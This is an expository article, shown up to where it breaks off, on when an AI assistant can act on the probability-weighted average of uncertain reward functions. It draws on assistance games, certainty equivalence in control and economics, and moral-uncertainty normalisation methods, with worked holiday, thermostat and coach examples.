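# When acting on the average of uncertain human values goes wrong

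## What does it mean for an assistant to act on the average of what someone might want?

An AI assistant works for a person without fully knowing what that person wants. Most AI systems avoid this problem by having a designer write down an objective, then searching for the actions that best achieve it. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI and points out that control engineers who minimise a cost and economists who maximise welfare work in much the same way. He objects that people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly.

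An alternative design assigns a probability to each of several candidate objectives and picks the action that does best on average across them. In 1662, Antoine Arnauld proposed ranking actions by their average result. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with a more personal measure of value that he called utility, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms. AI researchers took up uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions in the 1980s, but, as Russell observes, they mostly continued to treat the objective as known.

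### Reward, belief and policy

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person being helped. Doubt about the reward function is different from doubt about the facts. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an online shop employee who receives a refund request and can pay at once, refuse, or have the customer ship the item back for inspection. An assistant handling the request could be unsure of the facts, such as whether the item is broken and whether the customer is telling the truth. It could also be unsure of the employee's reward function, such as how much the employee minds a breach of the returns policy compared with losing ten euros.

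The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the reward functions the person might have. Before it has any evidence, these probabilities are called the prior. When the assistant observes the person's behaviour, it updates them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each reward function by how likely the behaviour would be if the person had that reward function, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

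This only works if the assistant has a model of how wants turn into behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a standard one, Boltzmann rationality, to infer reward functions from demonstrations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this model, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action to that person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best one. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that at $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, so their behaviour carries no information about what they want. As $\beta$ grows, the modelled person gets closer to always picking the best action.

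A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, given the situation and whatever the assistant has observed so far. The *expected reward* of an action is the average of its rewards under all the candidates, each weighted by its probability. Averaging the candidate functions themselves in the same way gives the *mean reward*, which is again a reward function:

$$\bar r(x) = p_1 r_1(x) + p_2 r_2(x) + \dots + p_n r_n(x)$$

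Here $x$ is an outcome and $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $r_i$. As long as the belief stays fixed, the policy with the highest expected reward is the best policy for $\bar r$.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a small example. A person needs office supplies, and values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The robot doesn't know $\theta$ and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The average value of $\theta$ is one half, so 90 of one kind has an expected reward of 45 and the mixed batch has 50. The robot should therefore make the mixed batch. Suppose the robot first watches the person make two staples, and knows that the person would do this only if $\theta$ were below one third. The average value of $\theta$ falls to one sixth. Ninety staples now have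 an expected reward of 75, while the mixed batch still has 50, so the robot should make staples.

Expected reward depends on a belief about what the person wants, so it can differ greatly from the reward the person actually gets. Bajgar and colleagues gave a learning system five short demonstrations in each of 100 small grid worlds. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward function. With a near-exact calculation of the belief, the policy that maximised the mean reward had an expected score of 112 but a true score of 75. The policy that was best under the true reward function had an expected score of only 64. It did not avoid places that the demonstrations had never covered, where the belief allowed for bad outcomes.

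### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The assistant starts with a prior over reward functions and learns by watching the person. A good pair of policies has a high expected total reward over the whole game. The assistant can forget the details of the history, because the current state and its belief about the reward function are enough to choose well.

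*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a version in which the person moves first in each turn and the robot updates its belief before replying. In its running example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. A robot that expects near-perfect play therefore doubles the odds of the first shape when the person places the block there. If the person wants the first shape but the robot initially gave it a 30% chance, the robot raises that to about 46%, still favours the second shape, and finishes the wrong structure.

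Each action in an assistance game earns reward and also carries information about what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats the tension between the two as central to the problem. The person can benefit from giving up a little immediate reward to make their preferences clearer. In the office-supplies game, someone with $\theta = 0.49$ would get slightly more immediate value from two staples than from one of each. The best joint strategy still has them make one of each, because the robot's much larger batch depends on what it infers from that choice.

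Many current assistants are trained differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a network called a reward model learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and further training pushes the assistant towards high scores. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that training for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. Their own assistant plays an assistance game in Minecraft, where it helps a player build a house whose design it doesn't know. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, but two are enough to show how the average behaves.

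### Mountains, sea, or a town in between

An assistant has to book a holiday for someone who wants either mountains (reward function A) or sea (reward function B). The right trip is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth −20. A trip to a town in between is worth 3 either way. The assistant can ask the person which they want. Asking subtracts 1 from the total and always gets a true answer.

| Booking | Reward under A | Reward under B | Expected reward at 50% belief in A | Expected reward at 90% belief in A |
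|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | −20 | −5 | 7 |
| Sea | −20 | 10 | −5 | −17 |
| Town | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If asking is not an option, the town wins at 50% belief in A, 3 against −5, even though the person would prefer the mountains under A and the sea under B. At 90%, the mountains win, 7 against 3. One piece of evidence, perhaps a search for walking boots, can raise that belief from 50% to 90% if it is nine times as likely under A as under B.

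The assistant switches between the town and the mountains where their expected rewards are equal. If $p$ is the probability of A, the mountains have an expected reward of $10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$, which equals the town's reward of 3 at $p = 23/30$, or about 77%. The threshold is high because, compared with the town, wrongly choosing the mountains loses 23 while correctly choosing them gains only 7. The same calculation for the sea gives a threshold of $7/30$, so the assistant books the town whenever the probability of A is between roughly 23% and 77%.

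### Three procedures that look alike

*Acting on the average* means choosing what has the highest expected reward under the assistant's current belief, as if it would learn nothing more. An assistant that does this makes the bookings above. It also never asks a question, because if its belief can't change, asking before booking the town only lowers the expected reward from 3 to 2.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, complain that maximising expected reward "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". This slightly overstates the problem, because at 50% the assistant avoids both the mountains and the sea only because it is uncertain. But taking the mean does discard the spread of possible rewards. The assistant would treat a second customer, who certainly dislikes both trips at −5 each and rates the town at 3, exactly like the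 one who would love one of the trips and hate the other.

A *plug-in estimate* replaces an uncertain quantity with a single value and then optimises as if that value were true. The result depends a lot on which quantity is replaced. An assistant that is 60% sure of A could plug in the likeliest reward function, treat A as certain, and book the mountains. That booking has an expected reward of −2, while the town would have given 3. Alternatively, the assistant could represent the person's taste as an ideal altitude, which is 2,000 metres under A and sea level under B. If A and B are equally likely, the average is 1,000 metres, so the assistant looks for a resort in the hills, even though the person doesn't want hills under either hypothesis.

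Averaging the rewards themselves is safer. If the plug-in estimate is a reward function that assigns each outcome its mean reward, then using it is the same as acting on the average. Plugging in the mean of $\theta$ works for the office-supplies robot because its rewards are linear in $\theta$. In some problems, the plug-in estimate gives the optimal action, a property that control theorists call *certainty equivalence*.

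Single estimates are nevertheless common in practice. Bajgar and colleagues note that the reward inference methods used in real-world settings, including Google Maps and vehicles in heavy traffic, generally learn just one reward function. This worries them because demonstrations are limited, and because several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are.

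*Full Bayesian planning* also maximises expected reward, but it accounts for how each action changes what the assistant will know later. An assistant that asks first can book the right trip whatever the answer, so asking has an expected reward of $10 - 1 = 9$, compared with 3 for booking the town at 50%. The reward functions, probabilities and goal are the same as before. The only change is that the plan can now depend on an answer the assistant does not yet have.

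People often describe both procedures as "maximising expected reward under uncertainty", which hides the difference between them. Russell grants that an uncertain objective can be replaced by its average when nothing will ever resolve the uncertainty, but "this transformation is invalid when there is the possibility of additional evidence". A short post by michaelcohen (2023), *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, applies this to safety: uncertainty about its goal does not guarantee that an AI system will act cautiously until it knows more. Its caution depends on how much it expects to learn. A system that expects to learn nothing acts on the probability-weighted mixture of possible goals, however unsure it is. If the holidaymaker is out of reach and the booking cannot wait, full Bayesian planning also chooses the town.

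So if an assistant books the town when it could have asked, the fault lies in ignoring what it could still learn, not in averaging. The practical excuse is that full Bayesian planning has to consider every belief the assistant might come to hold, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

Two other families of rules replace expected reward as the criterion. A *robust rule* ranks actions by their worst case over a set of reward functions, or by their largest regret (the shortfall from the best available action), so an assistant following it would book the town even at 90%. A *risk-sensitive rule* keeps the probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight, for instance by ranking actions on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result within a chosen worst fraction of cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) compares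 a method that balances expected return against CVaR with a worst-case rule and a risk-neutral rule, which uses expected reward alone.

### Where the average could go wrong

Some doubts concern the average itself. The 10 under A may not be the same amount of good as the 10 under B, and if nobody can tell whether it is, it is unclear what −5 means. If "50%" describes a crowd of customers, half of whom want each trip, it is unclear whom the town serves. A one-in-ten chance of a −20 holiday may also deserve more weight than the sum gives it.

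Ignoring what the assistant could learn later raises different questions. When is an answer worth what it takes to get it? If the assistant books the town every year and the person comes home mildly content each time, will it ever find out how they feel about the mountains?

Then there is the belief. What happens if the person wanted to stay at home, and neither A nor B was ever true?

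## When is acting on the average the right thing to do?

Those doubts concern what the numbers mean, what the assistant could still learn and whether its belief is any good. If none of them applies, the case for acting on the average is strong. A short proof shows that if an assistant has a fixed belief and will learn nothing more, no policy has a higher expected reward than the one that is best for the mean reward.

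### One reward function in place of many

Take any policy $\pi$ and let $d_\pi(x)$ be the expected number of times it leads to outcome $x$, with later visits counting for less if the assistant discounts the future. The policy's expected total reward under a reward function $r$, known as its return, is

$$V_\pi(r) = \sum_x d_\pi(x)\, r(x)$$

Now average the return over the candidates, using their probabilities:

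$$\sum_i p_i V_\pi(r_i) = \sum_i p_i \sum_x d_\pi(x)\, r_i(x) = \sum_x d_\pi(x) \sum_i p_i\, r_i(x) = V_\pi(\bar r)$$

The middle step swaps the order of two sums, so each policy scores the same under the whole belief as under the single function $\bar r$. The same policy is therefore best under both.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. They state their theorem for several ways of combining losses across states. The linear step establishes it only for the average loss, but that is enough here. The result makes planning much simpler in practice, because the assistant can compute one average and solve one ordinary planning problem instead of searching for a policy that does well across thousands of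 candidate reward functions.

They also tested the approach on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were imperfect: one had not finished learning the task, and the other planned ahead slightly less than the full time horizon. Policies based on the mean of the belief lost much less reward than those from an earlier method that inferred a single reward function. This was true even though the prior was wrong, since the true rewards came from a bell curve and the system assumed that all values in a range were equally likely.

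Some newer methods rely on the same fact. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict rewards from new behaviour. A network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the mean reward given the behaviour it sees, so optimising its output amounts to acting on the average. The paper proves that, with enough data and the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, the resulting policy is as good as the evidence allows.

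Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that the average ignores uncertainty and used a risk-averse planner instead, but they also point out that rewards are relative and their zero point is usually arbitrary. This favours the average, because moving the zero point doesn't change which option has the highest average. Suppose someone adds 100 to the reward of every holiday under A. With 50% belief in A, each trip's average rises by 50 and the town still leads by 8. A worst-case rule would switch from the town to the sea, although nobody's preferences have changed.

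The sums in the proof can be swapped only if $d_\pi$ is the same for every candidate, meaning that the policy leads to the same places whatever the person wants. A policy that asks a question breaks this requirement. "Ask, then book what the person says" ends in the mountains half the time and at the sea half the time. Each trip has a mean reward of −5, so subtracting 1 for the question gives this policy a score of −6. Its actual expected reward is 9 because the trip always matches what the person wants, which the mean reward can't represent.

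### Forecasts and shocks

Economists had found a stronger result half a century earlier, for a narrower class of problems. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 studied planners who make a decision every period while the world shifts unpredictably. Under the linearity result, the planner should average the rewards. Simon and Theil showed that, in their problems, the planner can average the uncertain quantities themselves, which would usually be a mistake in other problems.

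In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) compared two planners. One works out the best full strategy, in which each later action depends on what the planner knows by then. The other assumes that every unknown will equal its mean. Under certain conditions, both take the same action in the first period. Theil later credited this first-period theorem to Simon in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, and described the method as maximising as if there were no uncertainty, then replacing the random variables in the answer with their expectations. One early application was to a paint factory.

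Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the conditions under which acting on the average is right. The objective is quadratic, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus a random shock that follows a bell curve.

A central bank trying to hit an inflation target shows why this works. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, uses a model in which next period's inflation, measured from the target, is $ay - bu + \varepsilon$. Here $y$ is current inflation, $u$ is the real interest rate relative to its neutral level, and $\varepsilon$ is a shock with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The bank wants to keep the expected squared miss small:

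$$E\big[(ay - bu + \varepsilon)^2\big] = (ay - bu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the shock is zero on average. What remains is the square of the expected miss plus a variance that does not contain $u$. The bank can do nothing about the variance, so it sets $u = ay/b$, which is what it would do if there were no shocks at all. (If $b$ is uncertain too, the variance grows with $u^2$ and this argument fails.)

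Over many periods the algebra is longer, but the result has the same form. Hansen and Sargent write the best achievable value as a quadratic function of the current state minus a constant. The size of the shocks affects only the constant. Smaller shocks would therefore make a planner better off, but they would not change the best action.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes a numerical check. The state drifts towards zero by 10% a period, the action adds to it, and the loss is the square of the state plus the square of the action. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best action stays at about −0.52 times the current state, but the expected discounted loss caused by the noise rises from 0 to about 250.

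Theil's result covers only the first action. In the next period, the planner makes a new forecast from what has happened so far and repeats the same two steps.

### Estimate first, then control

Simon and Theil's planner can see the current state, but engineers often have only noisy measurements of it, such as when they steer a spacecraft. Control theorists call the standard version of this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, because it has linear dynamics, quadratic costs, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in both the system and the sensors.

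The solution has two parts, which engineers can design separately. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the next measurement, then corrects the estimate by some fraction of the difference between the prediction and the actual measurement. The controller then multiplies the estimate by a number (or a matrix, when there are several variables) taken from the solution to the same problem without uncertainty. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, calls this property remarkable and regards it as essentially the same as what economists call certainty equivalence.

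It is remarkable because the two halves seem to contradict each other. The controller's formula assumes the state is known exactly, and the filter's assumes the actions were fixed in advance. Neither assumption holds once the controller and filter are connected. The arrangement also had practical appeal in 1972, when solving a realistic problem directly needed far more computer memory than anyone had.

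Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, go through the usual proof. After some rearranging, the only part of the expected cost that the controller can influence is the squared gap between its action $u$ and the ideal action $Kx$, where $x$ is the true state. With one variable, and with $\hat x$ as the estimate and $\Sigma$ as the variance of its error, this gap splits in two:

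$$E\big[(u - Kx)^2\big] = E\big[(u - K\hat x)^2\big] + K^2\Sigma$$

This is the same calculation as the central bank's. If $\Sigma$ does not depend on $u$, the last term is a constant, so the best action is $u = K\hat x$.

So the answer depends on whether the controller's actions can change how accurate its estimates are. In a linear system they can't. The estimate accounts for each action the controller takes, so the action moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount and leaves the error unchanged. Athans notes that engineers can calculate the filter's accuracy at every future moment before switching the system on. An unusual action would reveal no more than an ordinary one, so there is no reason to experiment.

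Georgiou and Lindquist report that early papers often assumed, without checking, that $\Sigma$ was independent of the control. This is harmless in discrete time. In continuous time, a nonlinear controller produces signals that are no longer normally distributed, and showing that it extracts no extra information requires a proof.

"Separation" also has a broader meaning, easily confused with using only the mean. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that a very general class of control problems splits into an estimator and a controller, provided that the estimator passes on the entire probability distribution over states. Assistance games have this property too, but that doesn't justify replacing the belief with its mean, because the controller may need the rest of the distribution and may need to choose actions partly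 to change that distribution.

### The thermostat

Even when a mean is good enough, someone has to choose which quantity to average. Van de Water and Willems (1981) show in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* that this choice can change the result. Suppose an unknown quantity is equally likely to be 4 or 16, so its mean is 10. If an engineer writes the same model in terms of the square root, which is 2 or 4, the mean is 3, and squaring that gives 9. The system is identical, but the "equivalent" problem without uncertainty has changed. They avoid this ambiguity by finding the best action for each possible truth, then averaging those actions given what the controller has observed.

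An assistant that controls a thermostat faces the same choice. It knows that the user's ideal temperature is either 18 or 24°C, and considers both equally likely. It could average the ideal temperatures and aim for 21°C. Averaging in Fahrenheit would give the same temperature, because the conversion is linear. Or it could average the reward functions and pick the temperature with the highest mean reward. Whether this also gives 21°C depends on how the user's comfort falls as the temperature moves away from the ideal.

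First, suppose discomfort grows with the square of the distance. At a setting of $t$ degrees, the mean reward is

$$-\tfrac12 (t-18)^2 - \tfrac12 (t-24)^2 = -(t-21)^2 - 9$$

The uncertainty adds a loss of 9 at every setting, so both methods give 21 as the best setting. Averaging the best actions also gives 21. The user's unknown ideal plays the same role here as the shock did for the central bank.

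Now suppose the user is content within one degree of the ideal, for a reward of 1, and uncomfortable at any other temperature, for a reward of 0. The assistant that averages the ideals still chooses 21 degrees, where the user is certain to be uncomfortable. The mean reward is one half between 17 and 19 degrees, one half between 23 and 25, and zero elsewhere. An assistant that acts on the average reward therefore sets the thermostat to around 18 or around 24, and has an even chance of making the user content.

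| Setting | Squared discomfort | Discomfort proportional to distance | Content within one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | −18 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 21 degrees | −9 | −3 | 0 |
| 24 degrees | −18 | −3 | 0.5 |

In the middle column of rewards, discomfort is proportional to distance from the ideal setting, so every setting from 18 to 24 has the same mean reward when the two ideals are equally likely. If one ideal is even slightly more likely, it becomes the best setting. At 60% belief in 24, for example, the best setting is 24, while averaging the ideals gives 21.6.

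Users vary by degree in how well a compromise suits them. Suppose a user's comfort falls along a bell curve as the temperature moves away from their ideal. If the curve's standard deviation is 3 degrees or more, the mean reward across the two possible ideals has a single peak at 21 degrees. For a fussier user, whose curve is narrower, the mean reward has two peaks, and the assistant should choose one of them.

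So the mean-reward rule doesn't always pick the option in between, though it is commonly pictured that way. In the holiday example, the assistant booked the town because it was worth 3 under both hypotheses. Its location between the mountains and the sea didn't affect the choice. If the town had been a motorway junction worth −10 under both hypotheses, either of the other trips would have been a better choice, with a mean reward of −5.

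Averaging the ideals can also lead to choosing an option that is worse than another under one candidate and no better under any. For the user who is content within one degree, 21 is worse than 18 if the ideal is 18, and no better if the ideal is 24. Acting on the average never leads to this mistake as long as every candidate has some probability, because an option that does at least as well under every candidate, and better under one, must also have a higher average.

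### What the case rests on

All of this assumes that the rewards share a common scale. Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis doesn't change which option has the highest average, but multiplying those rewards can. If every holiday were worth ten times as much under A, the mountains would have an expected reward of 40 at 50% belief and the town only 16.5, so the assistant would book the mountains, even though the person's ranking of the trips under each hypothesis would be unchanged. The assistant therefore needs a reason to treat a point of reward under A as being as good as a point under B.

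The belief also has to be about one person, unless the people affected accept some way of weighing their interests against each other. If a thermostat has one user, 50% means we don't know which temperature that person prefers, and a setting of 18 has an even chance of being right. In an office where half the staff are comfortable near 18 and half near 24, the mean reward has the same two peaks, but a setting of 18 leaves half the staff uncomfortable every day. The proof is the same in both cases because it uses only the weights, whatever their source.

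Later learning matters if the assistant's action changes what evidence arrives, as a question does, or closes off an option that later evidence would have shown to be better. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller learns constantly, but its actions don't change how accurately it learns, and the quadratic cost lets it plan using its current estimate. A booking assistant that could send its user a one-line message, by contrast, can change what it learns by asking a question.

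Acting on the average is right only if the underlying belief is sound. Hansen and Sargent stress that Simon and Theil's planner knows everything about the model except the shocks. Engineers rarely know that much, and Athans describes Kalman filters whose estimates drift away from the truth because the model does not match the physical system. For re-entry vehicles and orbit calculations, engineers got good results by setting the filter's noise level higher than they believed it was, but only after much trial and error.

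An assistant needs a model of how a person's wants turn into behaviour, and errors in that model can be much worse. Schwarzer and colleagues point to a proof that, in some settings with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Skill at planning does not make up for an inaccurate reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a highly capable agent that optimises a fixed, inaccurate reward function does far more damage than one acting at random.

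## Can incompatible preferences be averaged at all?

In the holiday table, the mountains get 10 points under A and the sea gets 10 points under B. The assistant has so far treated these as the same amount of good, but we can't confirm from the person's choices that they are. If they aren't, the average itself is flawed, and full Bayesian planning has the same flaw because it also trades points under A against points under B.

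### The missing unit

Suppose A is true and someone offers the holidaymaker a gamble that gives the mountains with probability $q$ and the sea otherwise. The gamble is as good as the town when $q = 23/30$, by the same arithmetic that set the assistant's threshold for booking the mountains. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the value of both the gamble and the town by ten, so $q$ is still 23/30. Choices between gambles therefore reveal only the town's relative position between the worst trip and the best. In general, if a function $u$ describes someone's preferences, then so does $ku + c$, for any constant $c$ and any positive multiplier $k$.

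Only the multiplier can change the booking. Here are the expected rewards at 50% belief when the assistant multiplies all of A's rewards and leaves B's alone:

| Multiplier on A | Mountains | Sea | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.5 | 4 | 1.65 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 3 |
| 10 | 40 | −95 | 16.5 |

All three rows describe the same preferences under A and the same preferences under B, yet the best booking is different in each. The town is the best booking for any multiplier between 7/23 and 23/7, or roughly 0.3 to 3.3, so a rough idea of the scale would be enough here. Without one, the belief does little to determine the best booking. Multiplying A's rewards by ten has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the odds of A by ten, which would turn a 50% belief into one of about 91%.

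More data on behaviour won't necessarily show how A's and B's preferences compare in strength. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a system learning from plain comparisons can recover a utility function only up to transformations that preserve the order of the options. The Boltzmann model can recover more than the order, because it treats frequent mistakes as a sign that two options are close in value, but it still doesn't determine the scale. It contains only the product $\beta Q$, so someone with rewards ten times as large and a $\beta$ one tenth the size would behave identically. An assistant that uses the same $\beta$ for A and B is therefore assuming that their rewards share a common scale.

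### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers faced this problem when they asked how to act while unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. The rule averages it across theories, weighting each by its probability. If we replace the theories with reward functions, this is acting on the average.

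Their main argument is that moral doubt should work like any other doubt. Suppose a bet pays \$1 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should pay up to 10 cents for the bet, even though the digit is fixed. Similarly, someone unsure whether to eat chicken may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide.

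They also argue that the best choice under uncertainty may be one that no theory ranks first. In their example, Susan has three ways to use a medicine and is unsure whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way, and they think she should choose it. The town is this kind of option.

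Averaging presupposes that the theories share a unit. Sceptics argue that they don't, and that forcing a unit on them lets one theory dominate the average. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If one unit of total wellbeing counts the same as one unit of average wellbeing, averaging favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters. An assistant has the same problem if one far-fetched candidate reward function contains enormous numbers.

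The best answer to the sceptics is that some views can be measured on a common scale. Two versions of utilitarianism might agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals count. We can then naturally say that saving a human life matters equally on both. The holidaymaker's tastes are probably similar, because A and B differ about trips but agree about most other things, so money can provide the common unit. If the person would pay €70 to swap the town for the mountains under A, and €70 to swap it for the sea under B, the two preferences are equally strong. If the first figure were €700, the multiplier of ten would be correct.

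This works only if the yardstick has the same value under both hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues show how this condition can fail with an example that compares utilitarianism to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Under both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so we might assume that saving the second person has the same value under both. Suppose each person would gain nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of the years lived. For people aged 16, the prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For people aged 64, the gain is only about half a unit, so the exchange rate nearly doubles. An assistant that uses money as the yardstick could go wrong in the same way if people who love the sea also tend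 to have less money.

### Rules that try to do without a unit

One way to avoid putting theories on a common scale is to act on whichever theory seems most probable. Philosophers call this *my favourite theory*, and for an assistant it means acting on the most probable reward function. But the choice then depends on how finely we divide the theories. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants the mountains and a 40% chance that they want the sea, so it books the mountains. It then realises that "mountains" covers two slightly different reward functions, one for skiers and one for hikers, at 30% each. The sea is now the most probable theory, although the chance that the user wants the mountains is still 60%.

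Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the rule, reply that two theories count as one if you are certain they will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of prioritarianism. The variants agree on the choice at hand but differ in rare cases, so they count as separate theories and the rule follows utilitarianism.

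Choosing the option most likely to be best would fix the counting. It would also mean booking the mountains at 51% belief in A, however disastrous they would be under B. A defender can fairly object that "disastrous" assumes the disputed comparison, but that assumption can be quite weak. At 51%, the town is the better choice for any multiplier between about 0.3 and 3.2.

*Variance normalisation* takes the opposite approach and constructs a common scale. For each candidate $r_i$, we calculate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its rewards across the options, then replace the rewards with

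$$\tilde r_i(x) = \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and average as before. Multiplying A's rewards by ten also multiplies $\sigma_A$ by ten, so the change cancels and the assistant still books the town. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, support the method with a principle of "equal say": theories that are equally probable should have equal influence. A theory that rates every option the same has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that.

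The more obvious method, giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst options, does badly on this test. They imagine someone with 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so she shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer at the door.

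Variance normalisation also depends on how the options are counted. If the travel agent lists two identical beach resorts instead of one, the two standard deviations change by different amounts, and the belief in A needed to book the mountains rises from about 77% to 78%. MacAskill and colleagues respond that each option needs a size, so that splitting an option in two leaves the total size unchanged. This solves the problem, but someone has to choose the sizes.

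A deeper objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a choice matters much more under one hypothesis, giving the hypotheses equal influence discards that difference in stakes. Suppose an assistant is choosing between almond cake and plain cake for a guest who may have a nut allergy. The almond cake is worth −1,000 if the guest is allergic and 1 if not, and the plain cake is worth 0 either way. Normalising over these two cakes gives both hypotheses the same spread, so the assistant serves almond cake whenever the chance of an allergy is below one half.

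Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would avoid this by normalising over all the choices someone might face, so that a particular choice can still have high stakes. An allergic guest and a non-allergic one have similar preferences about most of life, so the allergy would remain serious. They also prove that normalising separately within each choice leads to cycles. When a choice has two options, this gives every theory the same spread, so the option with more total probability behind it wins, as in a majority vote. With three equally likely theories, the majority can prefer mountains to sea, sea to town, and town to mountains.

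To use the broader version, an assistant would need to know roughly how good an option is compared with everything else the person could ever choose. The article accepts that this is hard and presents variance normalisation as a standard of correctness, not a practical procedure. It supports the method only tentatively. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with the same three philosophers, goes further and concedes that the search for a principled normalisation failed "in a certain sense".

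Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a *moral parliament* instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. This protects minority theories, because a delegate can concede something minor in return for support on something important. The Nash solution is one way to make the bargaining precise. It maximises the product of the sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If A and B have one delegate each and would otherwise stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, they settle on the town. Multiplying A's rewards by ten multiplies every product by ten, so they still choose the town.

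However, the result depends on what happens without a deal. If the mountains are already booked, A's delegate has nothing to gain from any other trip, so the booking stands. Delegates may also gain by misstating what they want. According to the same forum post, no method of this general kind is immune to lying unless it lets one side dictate the outcome. This weakness matters much more if the delegates represent real people than if they exist only inside the assistant's calculation.

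### One traveller or a coachload

Suppose the assistant is now booking a single coach trip for forty people, and it knows that twenty have reward function A and twenty have B. The average rewards are the same as for one person when the assistant gave A and B a 50% probability each, so the town again has the highest average.

But the 50% now means something different. For one person, asking raises the expected reward from 3 to 9. Asking the forty tells the assistant nothing new, so if the question again subtracts 1, the group's reward falls from 3 to 2. If the assistant could book separately for each traveller, it would again have forty separate beliefs and should ask everyone. An assistant that records both situations as "50% A" can't tell whether to ask.

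Fairness also matters only for the coach, because with a single traveller there is nobody else to be fair to. On the coach, alternating between the mountains and the sea has the same average as going to the mountains every summer, but it spreads the misery among the travellers.

The main theoretical argument for averaging across people is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its premises as they apply to an AI system:

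- Each person's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function $U_i$ represents them.
- The AI system's own preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the system.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

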